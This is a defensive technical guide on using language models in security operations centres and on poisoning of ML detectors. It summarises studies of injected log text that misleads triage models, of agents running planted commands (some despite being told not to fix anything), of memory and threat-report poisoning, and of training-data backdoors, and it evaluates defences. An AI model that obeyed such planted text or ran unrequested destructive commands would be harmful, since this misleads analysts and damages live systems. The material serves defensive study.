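| The model's stored notes, or a threat report that it looks up | A way to get text saved, or to publish a report | Until somebody removes the entry |
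| Examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model | Access to the examples, or to a model that others download | Until somebody retrains or replaces the model |

### How many SOCs use them

Language models are common in SOCs, but it is hard to say how many can take actions. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 security staff surveyed for the training organisation SANS use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The question covered conventional machine learning as well as language models.

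Companies that sell AI security products have asked more specific questions in their surveys, and the results vary widely. In Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 77% of respondents in 2026 said their organisation's security tools included generative AI or language models, and 67% reported agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 40% had deployed AI in the SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Darktrace also found that security professionals want clearer explanations from AI before they let it act alone, so many of the 67% presumably still require a person to approve its actions.

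SOCs that use AI aren't necessarily satisfied with it. The Hacker News' *Only 10% of SOCs Say They’re Getting Excellent Value From AI* (2026) bases its headline figure on a survey of roughly 200 SOCs.

### Planted text in alert triage

Pandey and Bhujang made the most detailed measurements of how planted text affects SOC work. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and database intrusion, and added misleading text to one field of each malicious record. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sort the records, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested four kinds of planted text in four set-ups on each of the three tasks, using 120 malicious records for each of the 48 combinations.

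Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify a malicious record as benign, and text disguised as encoded data failed at every task. Two subtler methods worked much better. One was to falsely claim that someone in authority had cleared the record. The other was to imitate the end of the log and add a verdict. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marked and filtered | Marked, with fixed answers |
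|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Sorting | False ending | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | False ending | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | False ending | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Differences of less than about seven to nine percentage points may be due to chance. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and the errors in them were hard to detect automatically. The misleading summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They rarely used the label "benign", so a program that searched for a benign verdict would have missed nearly all of them.

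The researchers also built a simple simulator from earlier published results. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against the undefended sorting task, but the real rate was zero. A buyer should therefore ask which kinds of planted text a supplier has tested, because a product can pass a test of old-fashioned direct orders and still be fooled by a false claim of authority.

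These rates come from one model and artificial logs, and newer models may do better. But the test was easier than it could have been, because the attacker couldn't see the model's answers and try again, and the model read one record at a time. Planted text in one record might also change how the model reads others in the same batch, which Pandey and Bhujang did not test.

### Planted commands and models that can run them

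The triage model could only give bad advice, but the eight models that Shah (2026) tested in *LogJack* could also run commands. They investigated faults in cloud systems, which isn't quite SOC work, but they read logs in much the same way. Shah planted 32 commands in realistic logs and error reports, presenting many as the official fix for a fault, and ran each test five times. The test software intercepted every command before it could do harm.

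The second column shows how often each model ran the exact planted command when told that it could investigate and fix problems, and the third shows how often it ran any dangerous command under the same instruction. The fourth shows how often it ran dangerous commands when the logs were harmless. For the last column, Shah told the models to report their findings and not to carry out fixes.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command, harmless logs | Planted command, told not to fix |
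|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and none on the harmless logs, which suggests the planted text still had an effect. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to run a dangerous command on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, so planted text can't explain all of its errors. Sonnet flagged planted text in 72% of trials, but spotting the attack wasn't enough to prevent dangerous commands. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a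 suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Shah tested these models in April 2026, and several companies have released newer ones since. The wide range still suggests that changing the model behind a product can greatly change the product's risk, so an operator should repeat the tests after every model change.

Tools can also bring misleading text into the prompt. A model chooses a tool by reading a description that the tool's server provides, and a malicious server could describe its tool falsely. *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of agents that investigate and contain attacks, comes closest to connecting this problem to security operations, but it lists malicious tool descriptions among the risks that its experiments leave out. There is therefore no measured success rate to apply to a SOC.

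### False memories and false threat reports

Text planted in a log can affect how a model handles later records only if the model saves something from it. Many agents keep notes between sessions, for example that a certain server always produces a certain alert. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that agents retrieve these notes without checking where they came from. Its attacks on the memories of two agents, neither of them a security tool, succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and existing defences against prompt injection stopped only some of the attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds that one earlier attack through tool inputs worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so deleting duplicates would prevent it.

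A real attack can also lead a defence to adopt a harmful policy. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a system that writes a new policy after observing harmful behaviour. The attacker carries out a real attack, and the system responds with a policy that keeps blocking the attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. Attackers similarly induced the worm filters of the mid-2000s to block legitimate traffic. Checking who wrote each entry in memory wouldn't expose the problem, because the defence wrote the policy itself.

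Attackers can also plant false information in the threat reports that a language model reads. The model's training data doesn't cover attacks that appeared after it was trained, so many systems search recent reports and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. Much of this material comes from open sources, to which an attacker can contribute. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) warns that false reports could send analysts after imaginary threats, hide real attacks or lead to harmful changes in settings. Checking the content is difficult when a threat is new and the attacker can copy the style of genuine reports.

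Their defence scores the source instead. It treats a later report that continues an earlier one's discussion as citing it, and a report gains authority when other authoritative reports cite it. The system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, chosen for relevance, and keeps the half with the highest authority. In a small trial with five questions about hacker groups, the model answered four correctly despite the false reports. For the fifth, the search had found only false reports, so ranking them couldn't help. That could easily happen with a new threat, when few genuine reports exist. The researchers also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the scoring and so wouldn't publish false reports that supported one another.

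### What 250 documents did

Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a language model, as it can in a traffic classifier. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how many poisoned documents this takes (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish.

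When the training text included 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share.

These were general language models not trained to detect threats, and producing gibberish is very different from hiding an intrusion. Anthropic itself describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes. The documents were part of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor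 that made a model switch from English to German.

A SOC is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to pretrain one. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If this also holds for models that sort alerts, the water company can't rely on a large archive of accurate tickets to dilute a few hundred false ones. It should rank the routes into a language model's training data by how many examples an attacker could add, as well as by the share of the data they would make up.

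*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that poisoned records of web browsing and tool use can plant a backdoor in an agent, so that it performs a harmful action when it meets a trigger phrase. Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and downloadable models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Neither work concerns alert triage, but a SOC that fine-tunes an agent on its own past actions would be training it in a similar way.

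### Defences with measured results

Marking log fields as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in them helps only partly. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Marking the fields and limiting the model to fixed answers reduced it to 11.8%. These averages include two kinds of planted text that hardly ever worked. For false authority and false endings alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. These figures are more relevant because an attacker can choose the more effective methods.

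A separate screening program can check text before the model reads it. Koutidis and colleagues planted text in 200 log entries. The model alone recognised 25.0% of them as attacks, and a screening layer raised this to 94.5% while wrongly blocking one of 1,000 harmless log lines. In Shah's tests, however, Microsoft's commercial scanner detected only one of the 32 planted commands and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same commands outside a log.

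The test material probably explains much of the difference. Koutidis and colleagues took their planted text from public collections of requests for harmful content, which look out of place in a log. Shah's commands often looked like routine maintenance. The 94.5% may therefore be a poor guide to results on text that imitates an analyst's note.

Screening also raised the median time per check from 0.3 to 14 seconds on a single desktop computer. At that speed, the 1,095 daily alerts in the first section's worked example would take about 4.3 hours, and the 10,095 alerts after poisoning would take almost 40 hours, so one computer could not keep up. A faster version that used a small model to decide which inputs needed the full check caught only 58% of the attacks. The operator also has to send blocked records to an analyst, or an attacker could plant obvious attack text to keep the model from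 reading an alert.

Training the model to resist planted text looks promising. *SecureCAI* (2026) reports that such training reduced the average success rate of attacks on a security assistant from 80.4% to 4.3%. Filtering the input made the assistant about 15% worse at its normal work, because genuine evidence of an attack often resembles planted text. But *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites filters that used the structure of the records to block planted telemetry without hurting normal performance.

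Koutidis and colleagues also limited what their model could do. The model chooses an action from a short list and supplies a detail such as an address. Other software then checks the detail's format and builds the command. In a live exercise, these limits stopped the model's mistakes before any command was sent. But they can't make every choice safe. The address of the company's own mail server would pass the format check, so the operator also needs a list of machines that the model may never block.

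### Defences that rest mainly on reasoning

Shah recommends giving the model read-only access and requiring a person to approve any change, but tested neither. The case for read-only access is still strong, because a model without a command tool can't run a planted command. The limit has to be set on the model's access token, as with any other program, because Llama still ran 30% of the planted commands after being told not to fix anything. Read-only access doesn't protect the model's summaries, which failed in Pandey and Bhujang's tests even without any tools.

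Approval depends on what the approver reads. If an analyst sees only the model's summary, the planted text may have misled both of them. The approval screen should show the original record, with the attacker-controlled fields clearly marked. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) similarly advises that every summary should lead back to specific log lines and times. (Whether a busy analyst will read them is a separate problem.)

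The same survey recommends using language models alongside conventional detectors, not in place of them. This advice also hasn't been tested directly, but there is evidence that the models shouldn't work alone. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to investigate reconstructed intrusions, with nobody trying to mislead them. On average, the models found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could reveal, and cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. The results were also unstable. When the models had only logs from individual machines, overall coverage fell by 1.6 percentage points, but 35.5% of the actions they had previously covered no longer had sufficient citations, even though the evidence was still in the logs.

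Running both tools helps only if the model can't overrule the detector. In the worked example, the detector flags 95 malicious events. If all of them carried a false claim of authority and the model closed 33%, as it did in the fixed-answer test, only about 64 would be left for analysts to find. The company could let the model sort the queue but not close alerts, but its two analysts can review only 192 of the 1,095 alerts a day, so they wouldn't reach those near the bottom. The company could therefore reserve some of those 192 reviews for the alerts that the detector scores highest, wherever the model has placed them.

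## Choosing defences for the training data

A company with two security analysts can't adopt every published defence against poisoning at once. It makes sense to start with measures that don't change the model, such as recording where each training record came from, before trying new training methods. Each defence has a known weakness, so the team also needs to know which attacks it must still handle by other means.

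### Recording where the data came from

A provenance record shows who supplied a piece of data, when it arrived and what anyone has done to it since. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. It also recommends giving each dataset a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Anyone who revises a record signs the new version and stores it as a separate entry. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the guidance advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

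An intruder with an administrator's account could still alter the water company's stored connection logs, but the altered rows would no longer match their hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for the network detector's 2 million rows would fill only 64 MB. The main demand is on staff time, because somebody has to look after the signing keys and keep the ledger out of the administrator's reach. If a training run is aborted, the old model also stays in service until somebody finishes the audit.

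Hashes also help protect the public malware dataset if it consists of links. NSA estimates that an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. If the publisher lists a hash beside each link, the company can check each downloaded file and discard any that have changed.

NIST gives similar advice for targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It recommends controlling access to the data, checking the data, and requiring proof of the data's origin and integrity. It is more optimistic about poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance, since ordinary measures such as precision and recall usually reveal the damage.

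Provenance can't show that a record is harmless. When an outsider visits the company's website, the right sensor records a real connection and signs it correctly. An employee's account that releases a malicious file from quarantine also produces a genuine, correctly signed record. Provenance and access control therefore work best against people who change existing data. Against people who add data, they mainly help by showing how much each source has supplied, which the company needs to know before it can limit each source's contribution.

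### Limiting what one source can contribute

The outsider who keeps connecting to one port of the water company's website can alter 4.3% of the network detector's training rows. If the company trains on only a random 20,000 of that port's 86,400 rows, the outsider's share falls to about 1%. Kloft and Laskov's bound is v/(1 − v), where v is the outsider's share, so the outsider could then move a centroid detector's centre by at most 0.010 radii. The nearest exploit in their test needed a shift of 0.058 radii.

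The limit has to apply to something an attacker can't easily multiply. A botnet can get around a limit on the rows from each outside address, but not a limit on the total rows for one port. For quarantine releases, the company could count no more than five labels a month from each employee. A hijacked account that releases 30 malicious files would then supply 5 of 305 labels, or 1.6%, instead of 9%. Few employees would reach the limit, since 600 of them together normally supply only 300 labels a month.

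Dropping rows means the detector learns less about the company's public website and may raise more false alarms there. A limit also doesn't stop attacks that need less poison than it allows. Severi and colleagues' backdoor worked well against gradient boosting with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, half of what this limit allows. The company should therefore base the limit on the smallest share of poisoned data that hid an attack in its own tests.

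Shared models also need limits on each partner's influence. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes an anomaly detector for program launches that combines models from many clients, any of which could be malicious. With thousands of clients, each can have a tiny share of the influence, but each of the water company's five utilities has a fifth. Their coordinator could instead limit the size of each partner's change to the model, which is called clipping. According to NIST, this helps to some extent but usually lowers accuracy. Other coordinators exclude partners whose changes look unusual, but attackers can evade this by designing changes that look ordinary.

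For data collected from the web, the NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. Similarly, a threat feed could use an address as a training label only after two members report it. But the members have to reach their verdicts separately. Antivirus companies have copied one another's verdicts, so feed members may do the same.

### Delaying retraining and stopping it

A predictable schedule lets an attacker plant data just before the system collects it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month, and the NSA cites an analysis in which attackers who timed their edits well could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The NSA suggests collecting the pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. The water company's file classifier has the same weakness if it retrains on the first of every month with the latest verdicts. The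 two-week quarantine suggested earlier for new records would help too, because false verdicts would have to go unnoticed for that long before they could do harm.

The delay is only useful if somebody looks at the data in the meantime. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* recommends freezing updates when the data drift unusually and asking an analyst to approve large changes. For example, it suggests raising an alert when an important feature changes by more than 20%.

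That figure would be too high to catch the slow attack on the Abilene network, whose three weekly increases of 5% compound to 15.8%. A check that compared each week only with the one before would have measured only a 5% increase each time. The company needs a lower limit and an old, fixed baseline.

The company can also stop updating the model when false alarms rise, as Kloft and Laskov assume in their analysis of the centroid detector. Before putting a new model into service, the company tests it on benign events that it has verified and kept out of training. The test set has to be large enough to reveal a rise in the false-positive rate. With 10,000 events, a model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% should flag about 10 and a model with a rate of 0.5% about 50, so a limit of 30 separates the two clearly. With 1,000 events, the expected numbers are 1 and 5, a difference that chance could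 easily hide.

This check misses poison that doesn't cause false alarms, which includes most backdoors. An attacker could also trigger the halt on purpose, leaving the company with an increasingly outdated model. It is still probably the best value of the measures so far, because it is cheap and also catches bad models that nobody poisoned.

### Letting short-term models vote on the data

Filtering, or sanitisation, means removing suspicious records before training. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) observe that most attacks are brief, so they divide the training period into slices of about three hours and train a separate anomaly detector on each. They then test every packet against all of these small models. If a worm was active one afternoon, the models trained on that afternoon may classify its packets as normal, but the others flag them as abnormal. The system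 removes packets that too many models flag and trains the final detector on what remains.

The experiment used 500 hours of real traffic from three servers. The first 300 hours were used to train 100 small models, the next 100 hours were the data to filter, and the last 100 hours were the test data. The two detectors, Anagram and Payl, both examine short sequences of bytes in each packet.

| Detector and server | Attacks caught, unfiltered | Attacks caught, filtered | False positives, unfiltered | False positives, filtered |
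|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without filtering, Anagram detected none of the attacks because they were already in its training data. The improvement with filtering is impressive, but the researchers chose the voting threshold that gave the best detection, so the table shows the method near its best. Filtering also usually increased false alarms. On the www server, a false alarm rate of 0.34% meant about 2,200 false alarms in 100 hours, compared with 70 real attack packets. Cretu and colleagues planned to send suspicious packets to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server rather than to analysts, but few companies have such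 a copy.

The method fails when an attack lasts long enough to appear in most of the slices. Suppose the system keeps any packet that no more than 35% of the models consider abnormal. With 100 models, an attack that appears in 10 slices gets 90 votes against it and is removed, but an attack that appears in 65 slices gets only 35 and is kept. When the researchers put one attack into every slice, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The water company's 30 days of data would make 240 slices, so an outsider would have to reach 156 of them, which takes less than 20 days. Against a detector like Anagram, a single packet in each slice might be enough, and a limit on each source's share of the data would hardly affect so few packets.

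As a remedy, Cretu and colleagues suggest that several sites exchange models of the traffic they consider abnormal. In their tests with three sites, one of them poisoned, the exchange raised the poisoned site's detection rate from about 50% to 100%. Deleting everything the other sites considered abnormal took less than half a minute but at least doubled the false positives. Rechecking the training packets one by one took 11 to 33 minutes and kept false positives low.

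The researchers argue that poisoning every site at once would take considerable resources. That may be true for a large group of sites, but anyone can send the same traffic to five utilities' public websites. A dishonest partner could also cause false alarms at another site by listing its normal traffic as abnormal.

### Rejecting records that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues' defence for SpamBayes, which NIST lists as Region of Non-Interest, can also screen a detector's training data. The operator leaves out any record that makes the model noticeably less accurate on trusted data.

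This test suits wrong labels and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, where each message does visible damage. It is slow on large datasets because each test requires training the model again. Testing the network detector's 2 million rows one at a time would take 23 days at one second per row, so an operator would have to test them in groups, such as all the rows one employee labelled. The test also needs trusted data that cover the attacks the operator cares about. Backdoors and poison aimed at a single message or program usually pass it.

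### Poison that passes the filters

Most filters look for records that lie far from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when an attacker takes the filter into account. They used five common filters:

- distance from the average record with the same label;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two labels' averages;
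- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the record;
- what is left of the record after removing the data's main directions of variation, much as PCA does;
- distance to the fifth-nearest record.

Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of records with each label, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attack raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on a set of emails, and a similar classifier's error rate from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

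The attacker combined two methods, the first of which was to place the poisoned records close together. A single strange record is far from its neighbours, but six in the same place each have five neighbours nearby, so the last filter classes them as normal. A tight group also pulls a model towards fitting it, which helps against the filters that rely on the model's fit or on the main directions of variation. Averages are harder to move with 3% of the data, so the second method, used against the first two filters, was to calculate which positions within the permitted distance would do the most harm.

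Koh and colleagues also proved that, for two common linear classifiers and under certain conditions, an attacker can do as much damage by putting all the poison at two points, one for each label, as by spreading it out. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't stop this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to make each copy different. Removing near-duplicates might, but network traffic contains many nearly identical connections, such as programs checking for updates, and the detector has to be trained on them in realistic numbers to reflect how common they are.

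The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Attackers without this knowledge would probably do worse. The poisoned emails were lists of words, which might have looked odd to a person, and none of the older attacks the researchers tried got past the filters. A filter is therefore still worth having against careless attackers and accidental contamination. But a supplier who has tested a filter only against older attacks has shown very little about how well it would stop a determined attacker.

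There is little reason to expect these filters to work better on security data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that they generally assume poison lies far from clean data. NIST cites earlier work by Severi and colleagues in which two filters designed to find backdoors failed against correctly labelled poison in malware datasets. Filters can also remove too much data. When Lan and colleagues tried one on spoofed labels, it made two Android classifiers miss most malware.

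Combining a filter with other changes to training may work better. Paracha (2026) adds adversarial training, in which the model also learns from deliberately altered examples with correct labels. Across four kinds of model and three poisoning attacks, accuracy stayed above 90% and recall above 75%. These models were general-purpose classifiers, and an intrusion detector with a recall of 75% would miss one attack in four.

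### Making the model less sensitive to extremes

Instead of removing poison, a robust method tries to limit its effect on the model. ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed for network traffic, changes how PCA measures spread. Ordinary PCA uses variance, which involves squaring and so gives extreme values a great deal of weight. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation:

spread = 1.486 × median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

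Multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.486 makes it agree with the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the scaled median absolute deviation is 1.5. Changing the 14 to 100 raises the standard deviation to 39.6 but leaves the scaled median absolute deviation at 1.5.

No quick formula gives the directions with the greatest spread in this sense, so ANTIDOTE searches for them. It starts with one direction, tries a range of angles between it and each of the network's links, keeps the best, and repeats the search over smaller angles. This takes more computation than ordinary PCA. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a median, because poisoned data can shift an average.

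The alert threshold needed to change too. The older Q-statistic assumes that PCA's remainders follow a normal distribution. In the Abilene data, very large remainders were more common than that. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and sets the threshold at

c + k·b,

where c is the median of the squared remainders, b is their spread based on the median absolute deviation, and k depends on the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. An operator who adopted the new directions but kept the old threshold would be in trouble, since the Q-statistic greatly underestimated how widely ANTIDOTE's remainders vary.

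The researchers tested both detectors on two weeks of Abilene traffic. An attacker who added chaff when the link was already busy, raising average traffic by 10%, increased ordinary PCA's miss rate from 3.67% to 28%. The 2008 version of the test gave 24%, and Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes the increase as sevenfold. With 20% more traffic, PCA was almost as bad as guessing. An unrealistically powerful attacker, who could see the whole network and its future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with a 10% increase in traffic, and eventually to more than 90%.

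Under the same kinds of attack, ANTIDOTE missed fewer floods than PCA, rejected more of the chaff and protected nearly every route through the network. Its advantage grew with the amount of poison. On unpoisoned data, its error rates were almost the same as PCA's. Joseph and colleagues add that it kept a significantly lower false-positive rate under poisoning.

All the chaff in these tests was meant to increase variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to shift the median absolute deviation instead. That is harder, because an attacker must control about half the data to push a median arbitrarily far, but a smaller share can still move it a little. ANTIDOTE is also specific to PCA, so an operator with another kind of detector can use medians too but can't assume the same results.

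### Guarantees that count poisoned records

A certified defence comes with a proof that a certain amount of poison can't change a particular verdict, however the attacker chooses it. In partition aggregation, the operator divides the training data into separate parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each record by its own content. The operator then trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each added record therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote.

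Suppose 1,000 models vote on a connection, and 700 classify it as malicious and 300 as benign. Each poisoned record can at worst move one vote from malicious to benign, which narrows the gap by two. The gap is 400, so a tie takes at least 200 poisoned records. The verdict is certain to hold against 199 poisoned records, or 200 if the company treats a tie as malicious. If the attacker edits records instead of adding them, each edit may count as two poisoned records, because it can remove a record from one part and add a new one to another.

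In a training set of a million rows, the 200 poisoned records that the vote can tolerate are 0.02% of the data. An attacker who controls 1% of the rows has 10,000, or 50 times that limit. Even a unanimous vote would withstand fewer than 500. The outsider who alters one of the water company's rows every 30 seconds would pass 200 in an hour and 40 minutes, so the guarantee is almost useless for website traffic.

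Voting is much more useful where an attacker can add only a few records. Thirty false quarantine releases could change at most 30 votes, so a result of 700 to 300 would become 670 to 330 at worst. The roughly 130 flows in Thales's smallest backdoor could reduce it to 570 to 430. In both cases the operator doesn't have to find the poison or even know that it exists. However, the guarantee covers only poisoning of the training data. If an attack is changed so that it also fools unpoisoned models, the vote will still go wrong.

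The main drawback is lower accuracy. With a million rows and 1,000 models, each model trains on about 1,000 rows. If the data include 200 examples of a rare attack, at least 800 of the models train without one and may well outvote the others. The company could use 100 models with 10,000 rows each, but about 20 poisoned records could then overturn a vote of 70 to 30. Every model must also classify every event, so 1,000 models and a million events a day require almost 12,000 verdicts a second.

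NIST lists several variations, including BagFlip, which trains models on random samples and adds noise to both the training and the test data. It also notes that most of the backdoor defences it surveys were designed for image classifiers. A buyer should therefore ask for certified results on traffic or malware, specifically the share of test attacks that the detector catches and is guaranteed to keep catching after a stated number of records are poisoned. Ordinary accuracy figures or results on images alone are not enough.

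### Matching defences to routes

The water company could add the first four defences in the table to its existing pipeline without changing its models. The choice among the rest depends on the detector. For example, ANTIDOTE makes sense only for PCA, while partition aggregation suits the file classifier better than the network detector. Several of the gaps involve backdoors, so a supervised classifier still needs a check after training, such as the feature-by-feature test from Thales.

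| Defence | Routes it suits | What it works against | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance, hashes and access control | Stored logs, old historian records, public dataset, pre-trained model | Changes to existing data | Harmful data from a permitted source |
| Limits on each source | Website traffic, quarantine releases, threat feed, federated training | Poisoning in bulk | Backdoors that need few records; attackers with many accounts |
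| Delay and approval | Verdicts, quarantine releases, antivirus labels, threat feed | Sudden changes and errors that somebody can spot in time | Slow changes that stay below the limit |
| Halt when false alarms rise | All routes | Poison that makes the model flag normal activity | Most backdoors; attackers who want to stop updates |
| Voting by short-term models | Website traffic, stored logs | Brief attacks left in the training data | Attacks present in most time slices |
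| Accuracy test on trusted data | Verdicts, quarantine releases, antivirus labels | Wrong labels that do visible damage | Backdoors; poison aimed at one program or message |
| Outlier filters | Stored logs, historian records, public dataset | Accidents and careless poisoning | Poison designed to pass the filter |
| ANTIDOTE | Network traffic, if the detector uses PCA | Chaff that increases variance | Possibly chaff aimed at the median-based measure |
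| Partition aggregation | Quarantine releases, verdicts, small additions to a public dataset | Any poison, up to a proven number of records | Poisoning in bulk; rare attacks that most models never saw |

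## Telling an attack from ordinary change, and recovering

Suppose the water company's network detector suddenly raises half as many alerts as usual. The network may have changed, somebody may have poisoned the training data, a log source may have failed, or an intruder may have altered a setting. The analysts need to know which, because the right response to one cause can make another worse. Retraining suits a changed network (concept drift), but it would train the next model on any poisoned or incomplete records.

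| Cause | Signs | Test that distinguishes it | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | The shift follows a known change, such as new software, and affects old and new models alike | An independent sensor shows the same change, and analysts who check a sample find genuine, harmless activity | Assuming that any drift alarm means harmless change |
| Poisoning | Errors start or grow at a retraining, often for one kind of attack | A frozen older model correctly classifies records that the new one gets wrong | Checking only overall accuracy |
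| Broken data feed | One source goes quiet or one field goes blank, often after an update | An independent sensor counts records that the detector never received | Taking fewer alerts to mean fewer attacks |
| Compromised interface | Settings change without a request, or the model flags an event but no alert appears | A seeded attack disappears at one particular step, or the audit log shows an unexplained command | Replacing a model that was never at fault |

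The causes can overlap. An attacker who steals an ingestion key can use it to deliver poisoned data, and a long gap in a feed contaminates the training data. Analysts who find one cause should still run the remaining tests.

### Changing one thing at a time

A trusted holdout set stays fixed, so any change in the detector's score on it comes from the model or its threshold. Analysts need a separate score for each kind of attack. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* (2026) describes work by Paphitis and colleagues on electricity-grid detectors, in which relabelling 10–20% of one class badly damaged detection of that class but left overall accuracy largely unchanged. If a class makes up 2% of the holdout set and the model starts to miss half of it, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. A normal score doesn't rule out drift,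 because the holdout examples come from past network activity.

Running a frozen older model and the new one on the same live records helps locate the cause of a shift in alert rates. If both models' rates shift, the cause is probably in the records, but if only the new model's rate shifts, it is probably in that model's training or settings. The older model has to predate the poison, so it helps to keep weekly copies for several months. Some disagreement is normal because the older model gradually goes out of date, but a sudden gap after one retraining is suspicious.

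Analysts can test the software around the model by replaying stored raw data. They send an old week's records through today's pipeline, using that week's model, and compare the verdicts with the ones on file. If the verdicts differ, something other than the model has changed. For example, an update may have renamed a field, so that the pipeline now reads every byte count as zero. Microsoft points out that this kind of investigation assumes the same input gives the same output, which isn't true of generative AI. If a language model sorts the alerts, the analysts would have to replay each case several times and compare how often it gives each answer.

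Comparing independent sensors distinguishes a real change in the network from a fault in one feed. If two sensors show that night-time traffic has doubled, it probably has, though the comparison doesn't reveal whether an employee or an intruder is responsible. Heartbeats and signatures narrow down where records went missing or were changed.

### Two hundred harmless attacks

The fifth test covers the whole system. The company regularly runs harmless simulated attacks, such as uploading a lot of meaningless data to its own test server, and counts how many raise an alert. When one doesn't, the analysts check whether the record arrived, what score it got, whether an exclusion applied and whether the alert reached the queue.

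If the detector normally catches 95% of such attacks, it should catch about 190 out of 200. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 3.1.

A result between 184 and 196 is therefore unremarkable, but 180 is more than three standard deviations below the expected score. A healthy detector would score 180 or less about once in 375 runs, or once in seven years of weekly tests, so the analysts should investigate.

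The same limit can easily miss a decline in detection. If the true detection rate fell to 90%, about half of all runs would still score above 180. Combining four weekly runs makes such a decline much easier to detect. Out of 800 attacks, the company would expect 760 alerts with a standard deviation of about 6, while a detection rate of 90% would produce only about 720.

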